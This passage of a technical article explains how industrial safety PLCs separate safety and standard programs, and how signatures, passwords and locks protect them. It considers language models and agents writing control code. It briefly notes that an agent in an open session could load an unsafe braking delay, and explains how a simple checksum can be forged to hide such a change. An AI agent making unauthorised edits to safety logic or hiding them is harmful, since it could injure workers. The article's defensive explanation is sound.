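# Safety programs, standard programs and AI-generated control code in industrial controllers

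## What safety controllers, safety programs and standard programs are

A programmable logic controller, or PLC, is an industrial computer that runs a machine. It repeatedly reads switches and sensors, runs its program and sets outputs such as motors and valves for as long as the machine is on. A safety PLC is also certified to run safety functions, which stop a machine before it hurts someone, and it goes to a safe condition when it detects a fault in itself. Many safety PLCs hold two kinds of program. The safety program runs the safety functions, and engineers must review and test it, and document that they did, before the machine goes into use and again after every change. This process is called acceptance. The standard program does the production work, and no safety function may rely on it. PLCnext Engineer's *Safety-Related Area*, a help page for Phoenix Contact's programming software,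 defines "standard" as non-safety-related. Language models now write PLC code, and whether a factory can let them write the standard program without putting the protection at risk depends on how firmly the controller and its software separate the two programs.

### The scan cycle, the languages and the engineering tool

A PLC works in a loop called the scan cycle. According to Packt's *Understanding the PLC scan cycle*, the controller reads the inputs, runs the program, performs diagnostic and communication tasks, and updates the outputs. The cycle time is measured in milliseconds. Real products add other steps. Rockwell Automation's *Execution rules* list eight steps, including exchanging variables with other parts of the control system and sleeping until the next cycle is due.

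The controller copies the inputs into memory at the start of each pass, and the program works from that copy rather than the live inputs. Instrumentation Tools' *PLC Operation Sequence* explains that without the copy, an emergency stop pressed halfway through a pass could count as released in one line of the program and pressed in the next. Copying also causes a delay, since a button pressed just afterward has no effect until the next pass. At 10 to 100 passes a second, which that page gives as typical, the delay can reach 10 to 100 milliseconds, long enough for a fast robot arm to move some distance.

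The languages come from IEC's *Programmable controllers* (2025), the international standard that engineers know by its number, IEC 61131-3. (IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission.) Structured Text is the textual one and looks like ordinary programming:

`Conveyor := PartWaiting AND NOT RobotBusy;`

Ladder shows the same rule as contacts on a rung, like a relay circuit, and Beckhoff's *The PLC standard IEC 61131-3* recommends it for this kind of switching logic. In Function Block Diagram, signals run along lines through boxes that each perform an operation. Sequential Function Chart divides a job into steps with a condition between each step and the next, which suits a robot that must grip, lift, turn and release in order. The 2013 edition of the standard had a second textual language, Instruction List, according to PLCopen's *IEC 61131-3* (2013), but the scope of the 2025 edition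 no longer names it.

Engineers write, compile and download these programs with an engineering tool, such as Siemens' TIA Portal or Rockwell's Studio 5000. The PLC project in the tool contains both the code and the hardware settings, including each module's slot and address.

### Safety functions and how reliable they must be

A safety function is one protective action, such as removing drive power when a guard door opens. A basic guide to IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover (IEC, 2004). When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second, and the function must meet safety integrity level (SIL) 2. A hazard analysis determines what the function must do, including the distances and times, and a risk assessment determines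 the SIL, which specifies how reliably the function must work.

The safe state is the condition the machine enters when a safety function acts or the controller finds a fault. It usually means that the outputs are off, but a vertical axis with its motor off will drop. For such cases, DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a handbook on machine safety controls from Germany's statutory accident insurers, calls for extra measures such as a mechanical brake.

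SIL (safety integrity level) and PL (performance level) are two scales for the required reliability. SIL runs from 1 to 4 and PL from a to e, and both are based on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. SIL 3, the highest level used on machinery, corresponds to PL e and means a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ per hour, or roughly one dangerous failure in 1,100 to 11,000 years of running. SIL 2 corresponds to PL d, and its probability range is ten times higher.

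The designer finds the required PL from three questions in ISO 13849-1, the machine-control standard that the handbook explains. Is the likely injury permanent? Is someone in the danger zone often, or for long? Can they get out of the way? A robot arm can kill, and nobody dodges one at full speed. If operators go in less than once every 15 minutes, and spend less than a twentieth of the machine's running time there, the answer is PL d. If they go in every few minutes it is PL e. The 2015 edition also lets the designer go down one level where a hazardous event is improbable, and DGUV includes in that judgement the chance that an ordinary PLC starts a drive by mistake, software errors among the causes. So the quality of the production code can already enter the safety calculation, though no safety function depends on it. (The handbook follows that 2015 text. The current edition, the subject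 of Hauke, Bömer and colleagues (2025), in *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen*, dates from 2023.)

A safety function includes the sensor, such as a door switch, the controller's logic, and the device that cuts the power. The designer adds up the failure rates of all three, so an unreliable door switch makes the safety function unreliable even if the controller is certified to SIL 3.

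### Random and systematic failures

Those hourly figures describe random hardware failures, such as a relay contact welding shut, a transistor failing or a wire chafing through. Nobody can predict when an individual part will fail, but the failure rate across thousands of parts is fairly steady, so engineers can estimate it and design for it. They use two channels instead of one, and design the system to compare them and switch off when they disagree.

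Systematic failures result from mistakes, such as a wrong specification, an unsuitable part or an error in the code. Bell, a former chair of IEC's working group on functional safety, likewise distinguishes errors in specification and design from wear that causes failures at random times. A systematic fault remains until someone changes the design, and it causes the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. Redundancy gives little protection against such faults. DGUV gives the example of two ordinary PLCs in parallel that both fail because of one voltage surge. Redundancy is even less effective against programming mistakes, because a controller that runs its safety logic twice and compares the results (for example, through coded processing) will repeat the mistake and the results will match.

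How much do mistakes matter next to worn parts? The evidence is old but one-sided. For HSE's *Out of control* (2003), Britain's Health and Safety Executive analysed 34 incidents involving control systems, and FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the breakdown by primary cause:

| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
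| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The analysis dates from 1995, and 34 incidents in an awareness booklet are not a random sample, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. HSE maintains that the lessons still hold. Little of the list concerns the code itself. The largest category is specifying the wrong thing, and the second largest is changing a system that used to work.

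Safety programs have no calculated failure rate. IEC concedes that programmable systems are too complex for anyone to test every possible behaviour, so the standards regulate how people work. DGUV's *Safety-related application software for machinery* (2024) identifies the central requirement as a development process called the V-model. Engineers go from specification through system and module design to code, then through module and integration tests to a final check against the specification. A SIL or PL claim therefore combines a calculated figure for the hardware with evidence that competent people followed a careful process, and only that evidence applies to the program.

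### Two programs in one controller

Guard circuits were once built only from relays and contactors. When a door switch opened, a relay dropped out and the motor lost power. An engineer could list every way each part might fail. As machines became more complicated, safety logic moved into dedicated safety controllers that stood beside the production PLC and had their own wiring and software. DGUV still calls this arrangement, with two PLCs and two programming systems, the most far-reaching form of separation, and gives cost as the main reason for wanting a single system instead.

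A single system for safety and standard control is now an ordinary product. Siemens' training document *PROFIsafe and PROFINET with ET 200SP and SIMATIC S7-1500* (2021) describes one whose controller runs both programs and, by the company's figures, can reach SIL 3 and PL e. Fail-safe and standard input modules share one station and one network cable. The standard program can read the state of the guard doors and show the operator which one is open, without a second set of wires. Engineers configure and program everything in one tool, but they can write the safety program only in Ladder or Function Block Diagram, with a reduced set of operations and data types. During compilation, the tool runs safety checks and adds blocks that detect and react to faults.

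What used to be an air gap between two cabinets is now a rule inside a piece of software. The two programs exchange values through a data interface, a set of variables that both can reach, and DGUV sets conditions on it. Standard code must never overwrite a safety variable, and safety signals always have priority. In particular, nobody may join a standard signal to a safety signal with OR. The reason is easy to see in a line of logic:

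`Power := DoorClosed AND StopReleased AND StandardRequest`

Here the standard program can keep the power off, but it cannot turn the power on while the door is open. If the last AND were changed to OR, the standard program could turn the power on even with the door open.

A dependable boundary between the safety program and the standard program is useful because the standard program is generally much larger. The IEC treats a production control system that itself carries out safety functions as a safety-related system, so without that boundary, every line of conveyor code would have to meet the same requirements as the code for the guard door.

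### A robot cell

As an example, a robot inside a fence picks up parts that a conveyor brings in and stacks them. The fence has one guard door. An emergency stop, a reset button and a switch for choosing between automatic and setup mode are outside the fence. The safety part of the example follows the exercise in the Siemens document, in which a door and an emergency stop protect a sorting station.

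| Signal or action | Program | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Guard door, two contacts | Safety | An open door must cut the power |
| Emergency stop, two channels | Safety | It has to work when other protection has failed or someone has defeated it |
| Mode switch | Safety | It determines which protections are active |
| Reset button | Safety | A person confirms that the cell is empty |
| Power contactors for robot and conveyor | Safety | They are the means of removing power |
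| Conveyor start, stop and speed | Standard | Production |
| Part sensors and picking order | Standard | Production |
| Lamps, counters and operator screen | Standard | Information only |

When an operator opens the door to free a jammed part, both door contacts open and the fail-safe input module signals this to the safety program. On its next cycle, the safety program switches off the output that holds the contactors closed. The robot and the conveyor lose power whatever the standard program is doing. The operator clears the jam, leaves, shuts the door and presses reset. Before restoring power, the safety program checks the door, the emergency stop and a feedback signal that shows whether a contactor has stuck closed. In this cell, reset only permits movement, and the standard program restarts the conveyor after a separate start command.

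The conveyor appears on both sides of the table because the standard program controls when it should run, but it can run only if the safety program allows it. The conveyor is part of the safety function only because it can trap someone inside the fence. DGUV advises leaving out drives that cannot hurt the person at the door, since each drive included adds its failure rate to the safety function's total.

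In setup mode, a technician may have to stand inside the robot cell with the door open, holding down a button that lets the robot move slowly. Changing modes therefore replaces one set of protections with another, which is why ISO 13849-1 lists mode selection among the safety functions.

DGUV also lists manual reset as a safety function, and in the Siemens exercise the block that evaluates the reset button is part of the safety program. But the button itself, like the contactor feedback, is connected to an ordinary input. A false reset signal could endanger someone still inside the cell with the door shut.

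### How a generator produces control code

A generator is a language model, or a system built on one, that writes control code. An engineer types a request, such as "stop the conveyor when the pick position is full, and restart it once the robot has taken the part", preferably with a list of the cell's variables. Structured Text is the natural choice of language because the model returns text. For a Ladder or Function Block diagram, the model has to write the file format from which the engineering tool can rebuild the drawing. The engineer imports the result and compiles it. The compiler rejects misspelt variables and mismatched types, and the engineer can paste its error messages back to the model for another try. Once the code compiles, the engineer downloads it to the PLC, where it sets real outputs on every scan. An agent is a generator that can carry out some of these steps itself, through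 tools that import, compile or download. The compiler checks only the code's form, so it will accept code that restarts the conveyor while the gripper is still closing. That mistake is a systematic failure, present on every scan until someone finds it.

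## How a controller runs the two programs separately

The standard program, which might start a conveyor, and the safety program, which cuts the conveyor's power, may run on the same processor, a few milliseconds apart. IEC 61508-3, the software part of the general safety standard, permits this if the designer can show that the standard program cannot disturb the safety program. Manufacturers separate the two in different ways. Siemens uses one processor and computes the safety logic twice, Rockwell adds a second processor, and Phoenix Contact gives the safety program its own PLC.

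### Independence in space and time

When one computer runs both safety and non-safety functions, all of its software counts as safety software unless the design demonstrates adequate independence between them. The 61508 Association's guide for assessors, *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), has a matching rule for safety functions with different SILs. They all take the highest SIL unless they are independent of one another. The assessor looks for separation of every resource the programs share, including memory, processor time, inputs and outputs, and the operating system's own data structures. The designer also has to document why the separation is good enough.

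Annex F of the standard explains what independence means for programs on a single computer, which it calls non-interference. Spatial independence means that "the data used by one element shall not be changed by another element", particularly one unrelated to safety. Here, the elements are the safety program and the standard program. Temporal independence means that no element may make another malfunction by "taking too high a share of the available processor execution time" or by locking a resource the other needs. *Towards Assessing Isolation Properties in Partitioning Hypervisors* (Cesarano, Cotroneo and De Simone, 2022) quotes both definitions in a comparison of five standards.

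The spatial definition forbids the standard program from changing the safety program's data but not from reading it, so the operator screen may still show the state of the guard door. The temporal definition forbids only delays that cause a malfunction, so the standard program may slow the safety program down as long as an open door still cuts the power in time. Together, they mean that whatever the standard program does, the safety program still computes the right outputs from its inputs and delivers them by its deadline. Those inputs include values that the standard program deliberately passes to the safety program, which need separate rules.

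According to the 61508 Association, a designer can show either that the safety and standard programs are completely independent or that the design controls any violation of that independence. *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026), a paper on computers that run critical and less critical software together, requires both. Suppose a runaway loop in the standard program can delay the safety program, but a timer then switches the outputs off. This design would pass under the Association's reading but fail under the paper's, because the delay is still possible. The Association's reading is probably the right one, since commercial safety PLCs rely heavily on detecting a disturbance and stopping.

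IEC (2010) marks Annex F as informative, so its techniques are guidance and the obligation to show independence comes from the main text. Cesarano and colleagues list the usual techniques. For time, designers use fixed schedules or fixed priorities, monitor how long code runs, and calculate its longest possible run time. For memory, they use hardware that blocks forbidden accesses and store data redundantly or with checksums. A new edition is unlikely to change this guidance much, because the draft, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps Annex F with its clauses on spatial and temporal independence. Voting on it closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026).

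Proving independence is the weak point, because the proof must cover every possible failure of the standard program. In *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2013) pointed out that the IEC standard requires an analysis of non-interference and asked how anyone establishes that the analysis is sound. Nine years later, Cesarano and colleagues found that evaluators still lacked precise guidelines on what to test and how. Machine builders mostly avoid the problem by buying a controller whose manufacturer has already made the case for independence to a certification body. That case covers faults and mistakes, but the IEC standard leaves deliberate attacks to other standards, apart from some requirements at the hazard analysis stage.

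### Siemens: one processor for both programs

Siemens calls its safety controller an F-CPU, with F for fail-safe. The engineer puts the blocks of the safety program into runtime groups, and the controller runs each group at a fixed interval. When a group is due, the controller interrupts the standard program at any point, runs the group from beginning to end, and then returns to the standard program.

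Priority numbers determine which code can interrupt other code. In an example from Siemens' *Programming Guideline Safety for SIMATIC S7-1200/1500* (2023), the safety program has priority 12 and the standard program has priority 11 or lower, so the safety program can interrupt the standard program. Each run of the safety program needs 5 ms, and a full pass of the standard program needs 30 ms. If the safety program runs every 10 ms, it uses half of the processor's time, and a pass of the standard program takes 55 to 60 ms. If it runs every 30 ms, the standard pass takes only 35 to 40 ms, but up to 30 ms can go by before the safety program reads that a door has opened.

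The safety program constantly interrupts the standard program. This doesn't endanger people, but conveyor code that depends on each pass taking an exact amount of time will malfunction.

Motion-control blocks and other interrupt blocks can also interrupt the safety program in the middle of a run, because they can have priorities above 12. Siemens leaves it to the engineer to set priorities that prevent this. If the safety program takes longer to run than its interval allows, the CPU goes to STOP. A long loop in a high-priority block should therefore cause nothing worse than lost production time, provided that the engineer allowed for the longest permitted delay when deciding how far from the robot to put the door.

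Priorities do not protect data in memory, and Siemens relies on its compiler for that. The compiler turns the engineer's safety blocks into what Siemens calls the protection program. In the process, even simple functions, which keep no data between calls, become function blocks, which do. This is one reason why safety code may nest calls only eight levels deep. The compiler also adds verification blocks, which, according to the Siemens training document, run in the background and cannot be manipulated by the user.

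### Coded processing on bits

A controller with two processors can compare their results. If it has only one, it can use coded processing, which means computing the safety logic twice, in two different forms, and comparing the results. A single fault is unlikely to damage both forms in the same way. The simplest code for a bit is its complement, which is 0 for 1 and 1 for 0, though commercial compilers can use more elaborate codes.

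Take a simple rule for the robot cell:

`Power := DoorClosed AND StopReleased`

Call the inputs A and B and the result C, and let the controller store the complements A′ and B′ as well. By De Morgan's law, the opposite of "A and B" is "not A, or not B". The transformed program therefore has an OR where the user program has an AND:

`C′ := A′ OR B′`

If nothing has gone wrong, C′ is always the opposite of C.

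| Situation | A | B | C | A′ | B′ | C′ | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door closed, stop released | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Opposites: power on |
| Door open, stop released | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Opposites: power off |
| Door open, but a fault has flipped A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Equal: controller stops |

In the last row, someone has opened the door, and an electrical disturbance has changed the stored A from 0 to 1. The user program on its own would switch the power on with a person in the doorway. But A′ is still correct, so C′ is 1, the same as C. The check fails, the controller stops, and its outputs go off.

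The controller detects some flipped bits late. While the emergency stop is pressed, B is 0 and B′ is 1, so flipping A changes neither C nor C′. C is still 0, which is correct, so nobody is in danger. If the bit is still flipped when someone releases the emergency stop, C and C′ become equal and the controller stops. Comparing A directly with A′ would detect the fault sooner.

The controller runs a transformed program because running the same AND twice, though simpler, could miss a processor fault. If a damaged processor's AND always gave 1, it would give 1 both times and the results would match. The transformed program instead uses OR on complemented values, which is a different operation on different bits. The complement also exposes stray writes from the standard program. For example, an instruction that fills a stretch of memory with zeros would leave A and A′ both at 0, which is not a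 valid pair.

The controller can use other codes for numbers, such as a speed limit. One well-known code multiplies every value by a constant, say 7. Then 5 + 6 = 11 becomes 35 + 42 = 77, which is still a multiple of 7. Flipping one bit of a binary number changes it by a power of two, and no power of two is a multiple of 7, so any single flip in the 77 leaves a remainder when the controller divides by 7.

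Comparing results does not detect a skipped block. If the door opens but the processor skips the block that evaluates it, C is still 1 and C′ is still 0 from the previous run, so the pair looks correct and the power stays on. The controller therefore also has to check that each block ran, in the right order and at the right time. Siemens calls this logical and chronological program flow monitoring, and lists it alongside regular self-tests and tests of the processor's commands. The 61508 Association also expects a design to monitor its own control flow and data flow, more thoroughly at higher SILs.

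### Rockwell: a second processor for the safety task

Rockwell's GuardLogix controllers divide code into tasks, each with its own schedule. A task contains programs, and programs contain routines (code) and tags (variables). The safety task can hold only safety programs, which can hold only safety routines and safety tags. The manual for the newer models, Rockwell Automation's *GuardLogix 5580 and Compact GuardLogix 5580 Controllers* (2025), uses the same categories.

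Rockwell Automation's *GuardLogix 5570 and Compact GuardLogix 5370 Reference Manual* (2024) describes the hardware. In the 5570, a primary controller runs both the standard tasks and the safety task. In the next slot to the right is a second module, the safety partner, which provides redundancy for the safety functions. The engineer downloads the project once, to the primary controller, which then configures the partner. If the two processors disagree or lose contact with each other, the result is a major fault from which the controller cannot recover by itself. It never carries on with only one of them. (The Compact 5370 has both processors in a single housing.)

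Flipping A in the primary controller's memory should therefore stop the machine, as in the Siemens design, because the primary controller computes that the power may stay on and the partner computes that it may not. Comparing the two results is easier to understand than coded processing, but it requires a second processor.

Rockwell uses a timer called a watchdog to limit how long the safety task may take. If the task overruns the limit, the outputs go off. The engineer chooses the limit, which cannot be longer than the interval between runs of the task. The delay between a new input reaching the controller and the processed output leaving it is at most the interval plus the limit. With an interval of 20 ms and a limit of 15 ms, the maximum is 35 ms. The engineer then adds the delays in the door switch, the input and output modules and the contactors.

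In the 5570, only the safety task is certified for SIL 3, but Rockwell Automation also allows safety functions up to SIL 2 in the standard tasks, under conditions set out in a separate manual. It does not allow this in the standard task of the Compact 5370. In a plant that uses the option, someone who edits only standard tasks may still be editing a safety function, so keeping a generator out of safety code is more complicated than restricting it to standard tasks.

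### Phoenix Contact: a separate safety PLC

In Phoenix Contact's PLCnext system, the standard controller and the safety PLC each run their own application, with their own global variables and runtime configuration, according to PLCnext Engineer's *Safety-Related Application/Area*. Values pass between the two only through exchange variables that the engineer has set up.

This arrangement is the closest of the three to the old one with two cabinets, so the argument for independence is short. A runaway loop in the conveyor code uses up the standard controller's time but not the safety PLC's, and a stray write changes only the standard controller's variables. The two sides still share the engineering tool, where one project contains both applications. The tool's safety code editor therefore continuously verifies that its data are consistent and reports a safety violation if it finds signs of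 corruption.

### One network for both kinds of signal

The two programs share a processor and memory, and often a network too. The signal from the guard door often travels to the controller over the same cable as the conveyor's speed, through switches not designed for safety. The 61508 Association lists what can go wrong on the way: a message can be corrupted, late, out of order or lost, an extra message can appear, or an ordinary message can be mistaken for a safety message.

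Safety protocols handle communication errors at the two ends of the connection, so the bridges and switches in between need no safety certificate. In CIP Safety, the protocol that GuardLogix uses, every device has a unique reference made up of a safety network number and its own address, which helps prevent a misrouted message from causing harm. Rockwell Automation also lets only one controller command a given safety output.

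The input and output modules also run their own checks. Siemens' fail-safe modules compare paired signals, such as those from the two contacts of the door switch, and inject short test signals to check whether a circuit still responds. When a Rockwell safety module detects an internal fault, it turns off its outputs and reports its inputs to the controller as off. The safety program therefore receives the same signal from a faulty input module as it would if the door were open.

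### Restricted languages

Like Siemens, some other vendors restrict safety programs to graphical languages. GuardLogix accepts only ladder logic in the safety task. PLCnext Engineer has a separate ladder editor for safety code and lets the engineer choose between two language profiles. The full variability language has more elements than the limited variability language, including jumps, which skip over part of the code. The choice also determines which safety standards apply to the project.

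The restriction on jumps, for example, makes the code easier to review. Each conditional jump creates two routes through the code. Ten in a row can create 2¹⁰, or 1,024, routes, and a reviewer would have to check that every one still cuts the power when the door opens. A block without jumps or loops has only one route. It also takes nearly the same time on every run, so the engineer can choose an interval or a watchdog limit with some confidence.

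Coded processing also gives compiler writers a reason to keep the language small, because every permitted operation needs a transformed counterpart. The counterpart of AND is OR, but it would be much harder to find one for an instruction that can write to any memory address.

Restricted data types also help the reviewer. PLCnext Engineer has separate safety-related types for basic values and marks safety-related variables in yellow. It also traces data flow through the code and draws the leading safety signal paths as thick yellow lines. An engineer may connect a standard variable to a safety variable, but this is a type conversion and must follow certain rules, and the colours show the reviewer where it happens. For its own languages, Siemens claims only that a uniform display makes programs easier to write and to accept.

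All of this makes mistakes easier to find. It doesn't prevent them, since AND and OR are both on the permitted list.

### Virtual safety PLCs

A safety program can run on a software controller, which is a PLC in the form of a program on an industrial PC, instead of a purpose-built controller. Siemens' *SIMATIC Safety* (2023), the programming manual for its fail-safe systems, covers both software controllers and hardware F-CPUs, with the same upper limit of SIL 3 and PL e.

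A virtual PLC can run on a server in a data centre, away from the machine. *Siemens automation in mid-2026* (2026), a post on an automation firm's website, reports that the fail-safe variant of Siemens' virtual PLC, the S7-1500V, is the first virtual PLC to receive safety certification from TÜV, the German testing organisations. It also reports that virtual PLCs at two Audi plants ran for six months without downtime. This is encouraging evidence of availability for production, but it doesn't show that the controllers would stop a machine when someone opens a door.

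The post gives the certificate without the reasoning behind it. That reasoning could rest on coded processing, described earlier, which suits a server well because it makes few assumptions about the hardware. If a memory fault or another program on the server corrupts a safety value, the two results stop matching, whichever processor computed them.

Timing is harder to separate. Server software can give each program its own section of memory, but *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* points out that the programs still share caches, memory and the connections between them, so a busy program can slow down the other. The paper works on a partial remedy that gives each program fixed time slots on the shared connections. A safety controller uses a cruder remedy, in which fail-safe output modules expect regular messages and switch off when one is overdue. A slow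 server then stops the robot unnecessarily but safely. This again depends on reading the standard's two conditions with "or", because the modules react to the delay but don't prevent it.

For now, a buyer of a virtual safety PLC relies mainly on the certifier's judgement. Cesarano and colleagues studied partitioning hypervisors, the software layers that divide one computer among several isolated systems, and they describe certification as a remaining challenge. Safety standards such as IEC 61508 contain little guidance on particular isolation mechanisms, so the developer usually has to work out which mechanism satisfies which requirement. Mathematical proof of isolation is possible but expensive, and it is mandatory only at the highest assurance levels.

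### A wrong program that runs correctly

Rockwell Automation suggests conservatively assuming that the controller and its input and output modules account for 15% of the probability that a safety function fails when needed. Sensors and actuators account for the rest. Like the other failure rates, this figure does not include mistakes in the logic.

Suppose the safety program for the robot cell contains this line:

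`Power := DoorClosed OR StopReleased`

The line `C := A OR B` has the right variables and types, and OR is a permitted operation. On a ladder diagram, it differs from `C := A AND B` only in that the two contacts are side by side instead of one after the other. The compiler accepts the line and generates its transformed counterpart, `C′ := A′ AND B′`.

Someone opens the door while the emergency stop is released. A is 0 and B is 1, so C is 1. A′ is 1 and B′ is 0, so C′ is 0. C and C′ are opposites, as they should be, so the check passes. On a GuardLogix, both processors compute 1 and agree. On a separate safety PLC, the conveyor code doesn't interfere with this line of code. The program finishes on time, every block runs in the right order, and no stray write changes its data. But the robot keeps moving with the door open, and will do so every time until someone notices the error by reading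 the line critically or by opening the door as a test.

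## How signatures, passwords and locks protect a safety program

Coded processing, second processors and watchdogs detect faults while the safety program runs, but they don't protect against an engineer's edits to it. Suppose the robot cell's safety program gives the robot 0.5 s to brake after the guard door opens, then cuts the power. If someone changes that delay to 5 s, the controller will carry out the longer delay without a fault. A person walking at 1.6 m/s could then get 8 m into the cell before the power is cut, instead of 0.8 m.

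Manufacturers offer several defences against such a change, and people often confuse their purposes. A defence can detect that the program has changed, prevent the change, or prove who made it. A defence that does one of these well may not do the others.

| Mechanism | Job | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety signature | Detecting a change | Someone has to compare it with a recorded value |
| Project password | Preventing edits in the engineering tool | No help once someone has logged in |
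| Controller password | Preventing downloads of safety data | No help once someone has logged in |
| Automatic logoff | Preventing use of an abandoned session | Acts only after a period of inactivity |
| Safety-lock | Preventing edits and mismatched downloads | Its password is optional |
| Know-how protection | Preventing edits to one block | Values can still enter the block from outside |
| Key switch | Preventing changes at the controller | Works only in the right position |
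| User accounts and change log | Showing who made a change | Colleagues can share an account |

Some products combine these jobs. On Rockwell's controllers, for instance, nobody can edit the safety program while a safety signature exists.

### What a safety signature covers

A safety signature is a check value that identifies one exact version of the safety program and its settings. An engineer records it at acceptance, and anyone can later compare the record with the value in the controller. If the two differ, the controller is not running the accepted version.

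Siemens has four such signatures for its current controllers:

| Signature | Changes with | After the delay change |
|---|---|---|
| Collective F-signature | Any change to the safety-related project data | New value |
| Collective F-SW-signature | Any change to the safety program | New value |
| Collective F-HW-signature | Any change to the safety-related hardware settings | Same value |
| F-communication address signature | The name or identifier of a safety connection made with Flexible F-Link, a Siemens communication method | Same value |

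The collective signature contains the other three, so an engineer checks it first and uses the others to locate the change. Individual blocks and groups of blocks also have signatures, which narrow the search to the block containing the delay. Some settings affect more than one signature. For example, the time the controller waits for an overdue message from a fail-safe module is a hardware setting, but changing it also alters the safety program at the next compilation.

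The signatures don't cover the standard program, even when it runs back to back with the safety program. Siemens lets engineers attach a standard block that runs immediately before or after each pass of the safety program. Attaching one doesn't change the collective signature, because the block doesn't alter what the safety program does. But the block adds its running time to the pass, so a slow block can use up the time margin without changing any signature.

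Rockwell's signature likewise covers the entire safety portion of a project and nothing in the standard application, according to Rockwell Automation's *Safety Signature*. It is a hierarchy in which the safety task, each program and each routine have their own ID and time stamp. The company's *Safety Signature Hierarchy* adds that a collection of tags, such as all the variables of one safety program, shares a single aggregate signature.

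Rockwell Automation's *Safety Signature States* explains that when an engineer generates a new signature, the tool shows the changed elements and everything above them in blue. If the door delay is stored in a tag of the guard-door program, blue should mark that program's tags, the program itself and the levels above it. Unchanged routines may not need a new test, depending on the plant's validation plan. The time stamp is weaker evidence than the ID because it comes from the clock of the computer that generated the signature, which may be wrong.

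A matching signature shows that a program hasn't changed, so it doesn't rule out a fault that was present when the signature was generated. Rockwell Automation's safety advisory *Studio 5000 Logix Designer V3132 Safety Routines Will Not Execute* (2020) describes a fault in two versions of its engineering tool. After a particular series of steps, including compacting the project file and deleting cached data, some or all of the safety routines might not run, and the machine would lose its safety function. Rockwell Automation told engineers not to go online with such a project and generate a signature without downloading first, because the project file would then contain the fault. A plant that did so could have had a properly recorded signature and a guard door that didn't trigger the safety function when opened. Opening the door as a test would have exposed the problem.

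### Checksums, hashes and forgery

"Signature" is a misleading word for these values. PLCnext Engineer's *Checksums and Signatures* defines a hash as a cryptographic checksum, such as those of the SHA family, and says that a different hash indicates that the data have changed. It defines a signature as a hash signed with a private key, which lets the recipient verify where the data came from. A safety signature identifies a version, so by these definitions it serves as a checksum or hash.

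The difference between a checksum and a cryptographic hash matters if someone wants to hide a change. Take a simple checksum that adds up all the numbers in a program and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Changing the door delay from 500 ms to 5,000 ms adds 4,500 to the sum, which shifts the remainder by 38. A forger can restore the old checksum by lowering some unused number by 38. The cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a very common checksum in industrial equipment, uses a more complex kind of division, but a forger can correct for that too. A CRC is excellent at catching accidental errors, since a random error has only about one chance in 4.3 billion of getting past a 32-bit CRC. Nobody knows a practical way to calculate a forger's correction for a good cryptographic hash.

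Siemens's signature appears to be a checksum. Its manual uses "parameter CRC" and "parameter signature" for the same value of an input or output module, and its log of safety changes also compares CRCs. Siemens tells engineers to use the displayed signatures only to spot changes quickly. To establish that two safety programs are identical, they have to compare the programs themselves. It would be unwise to rely on the signature to detect deliberate forgery.

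Rockwell's newer signature looks more like a cryptographic hash than the one on the older GuardLogix 5570, which has an identification number with a date and time. The newer ID has 64 characters, the length of a 256-bit hash such as SHA-256 written in hexadecimal, but the length alone doesn't prove that it is a hash.

Even a perfect hash wouldn't stop an intruder from changing the delay and generating a new signature. The new signature would differ from the old one, but somebody would have to notice. Rockwell Automation therefore requires engineers to record the signature by hand and check it after every download. The record is only useful if the intruder can't change it too. A value in a signed acceptance file in a cabinet is harder to replace than one in a spreadsheet on the engineer's laptop.

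Rockwell does use private-key signatures for firmware, the controller's built-in software. According to its *Requirements for System Integrity*, firmware is digitally signed, and the update tool authenticates the origin of a firmware file before loading it. For the safety program, the manual's check relies on a person comparing two values.

### The project password and the controller password

Siemens uses separate passwords for editing the safety program and for loading it. The project password, which Siemens calls the password for the safety program, protects the data in the engineering tool. An engineer needs it to modify safety blocks, change the safety settings of a module or compile the safety program. The controller password protects the machine, and an engineer needs it to download a safety program, load hardware settings that contain safety changes or restore a backup that contains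 a different safety program.

Someone with only the project password can change the delay to 5 s on a laptop, but the robot cell will keep the old delay. With only the controller password, a person can't edit the delay but can load a version a colleague prepared, even if it's the wrong one. Siemens requires a different controller password for every controller on the network, partly to prevent an engineer from loading one machine's safety program into another by mistake.

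The controller password can protect the safety program while leaving the standard program open. Despite its name, Siemens's "Full access (no protection)" access level gives full access to standard code but none to safety blocks. A programmer can therefore download new conveyor code without knowing the safety password. On the older S7-300 and S7-400 controllers, the password can open both programs at once, so Siemens tells engineers to select a setting that write-protects only the safety blocks. A plant that wants to restrict a person or software to standard code should check this setting first.

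During tests and commissioning, Siemens allows every action without a password, provided the plant keeps people safe in some other way. Someone must set up and activate the protection before production starts.

A password also gives little protection once someone has entered it. With Siemens, permission to change the controller's safety data lasts until the engineer closes the project or cancels the permission, and the manual warns that it has no time limit. If the engineer leaves the computer with the project open, anyone who sits down at it can load a 5 s delay, and so can an agent connected to the same session. Disabling safety mode is an exception, because the tool asks for the password each time.

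Phoenix Contact limits how long an engineer stays logged on. According to PLCnext Engineer's *SafetyRelatedArea LogOnOff*, people who haven't logged on can read the safety program but not change it, and the software logs off an inactive user after a set period. For the controller, PLCnext Engineer's *Safety PLC Password Protection* gives a limit of ten minutes, after which the engineer must enter the controller password again. These limits help when an engineer leaves a session open over lunch. They don't stop a colleague who sits down after two minutes, and software that keeps working in the session may never count as inactive.

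Passwords also protect only against changes made through the engineering tool. A Siemens controller can receive a different safety program from a memory card, so Siemens requires plants to control who can insert one. Someone must unlock a Rockwell controller before loading a card whose signature differs from the controller's. The controller then takes its lock status, passwords and signature from the card.

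### Rockwell's safety-lock

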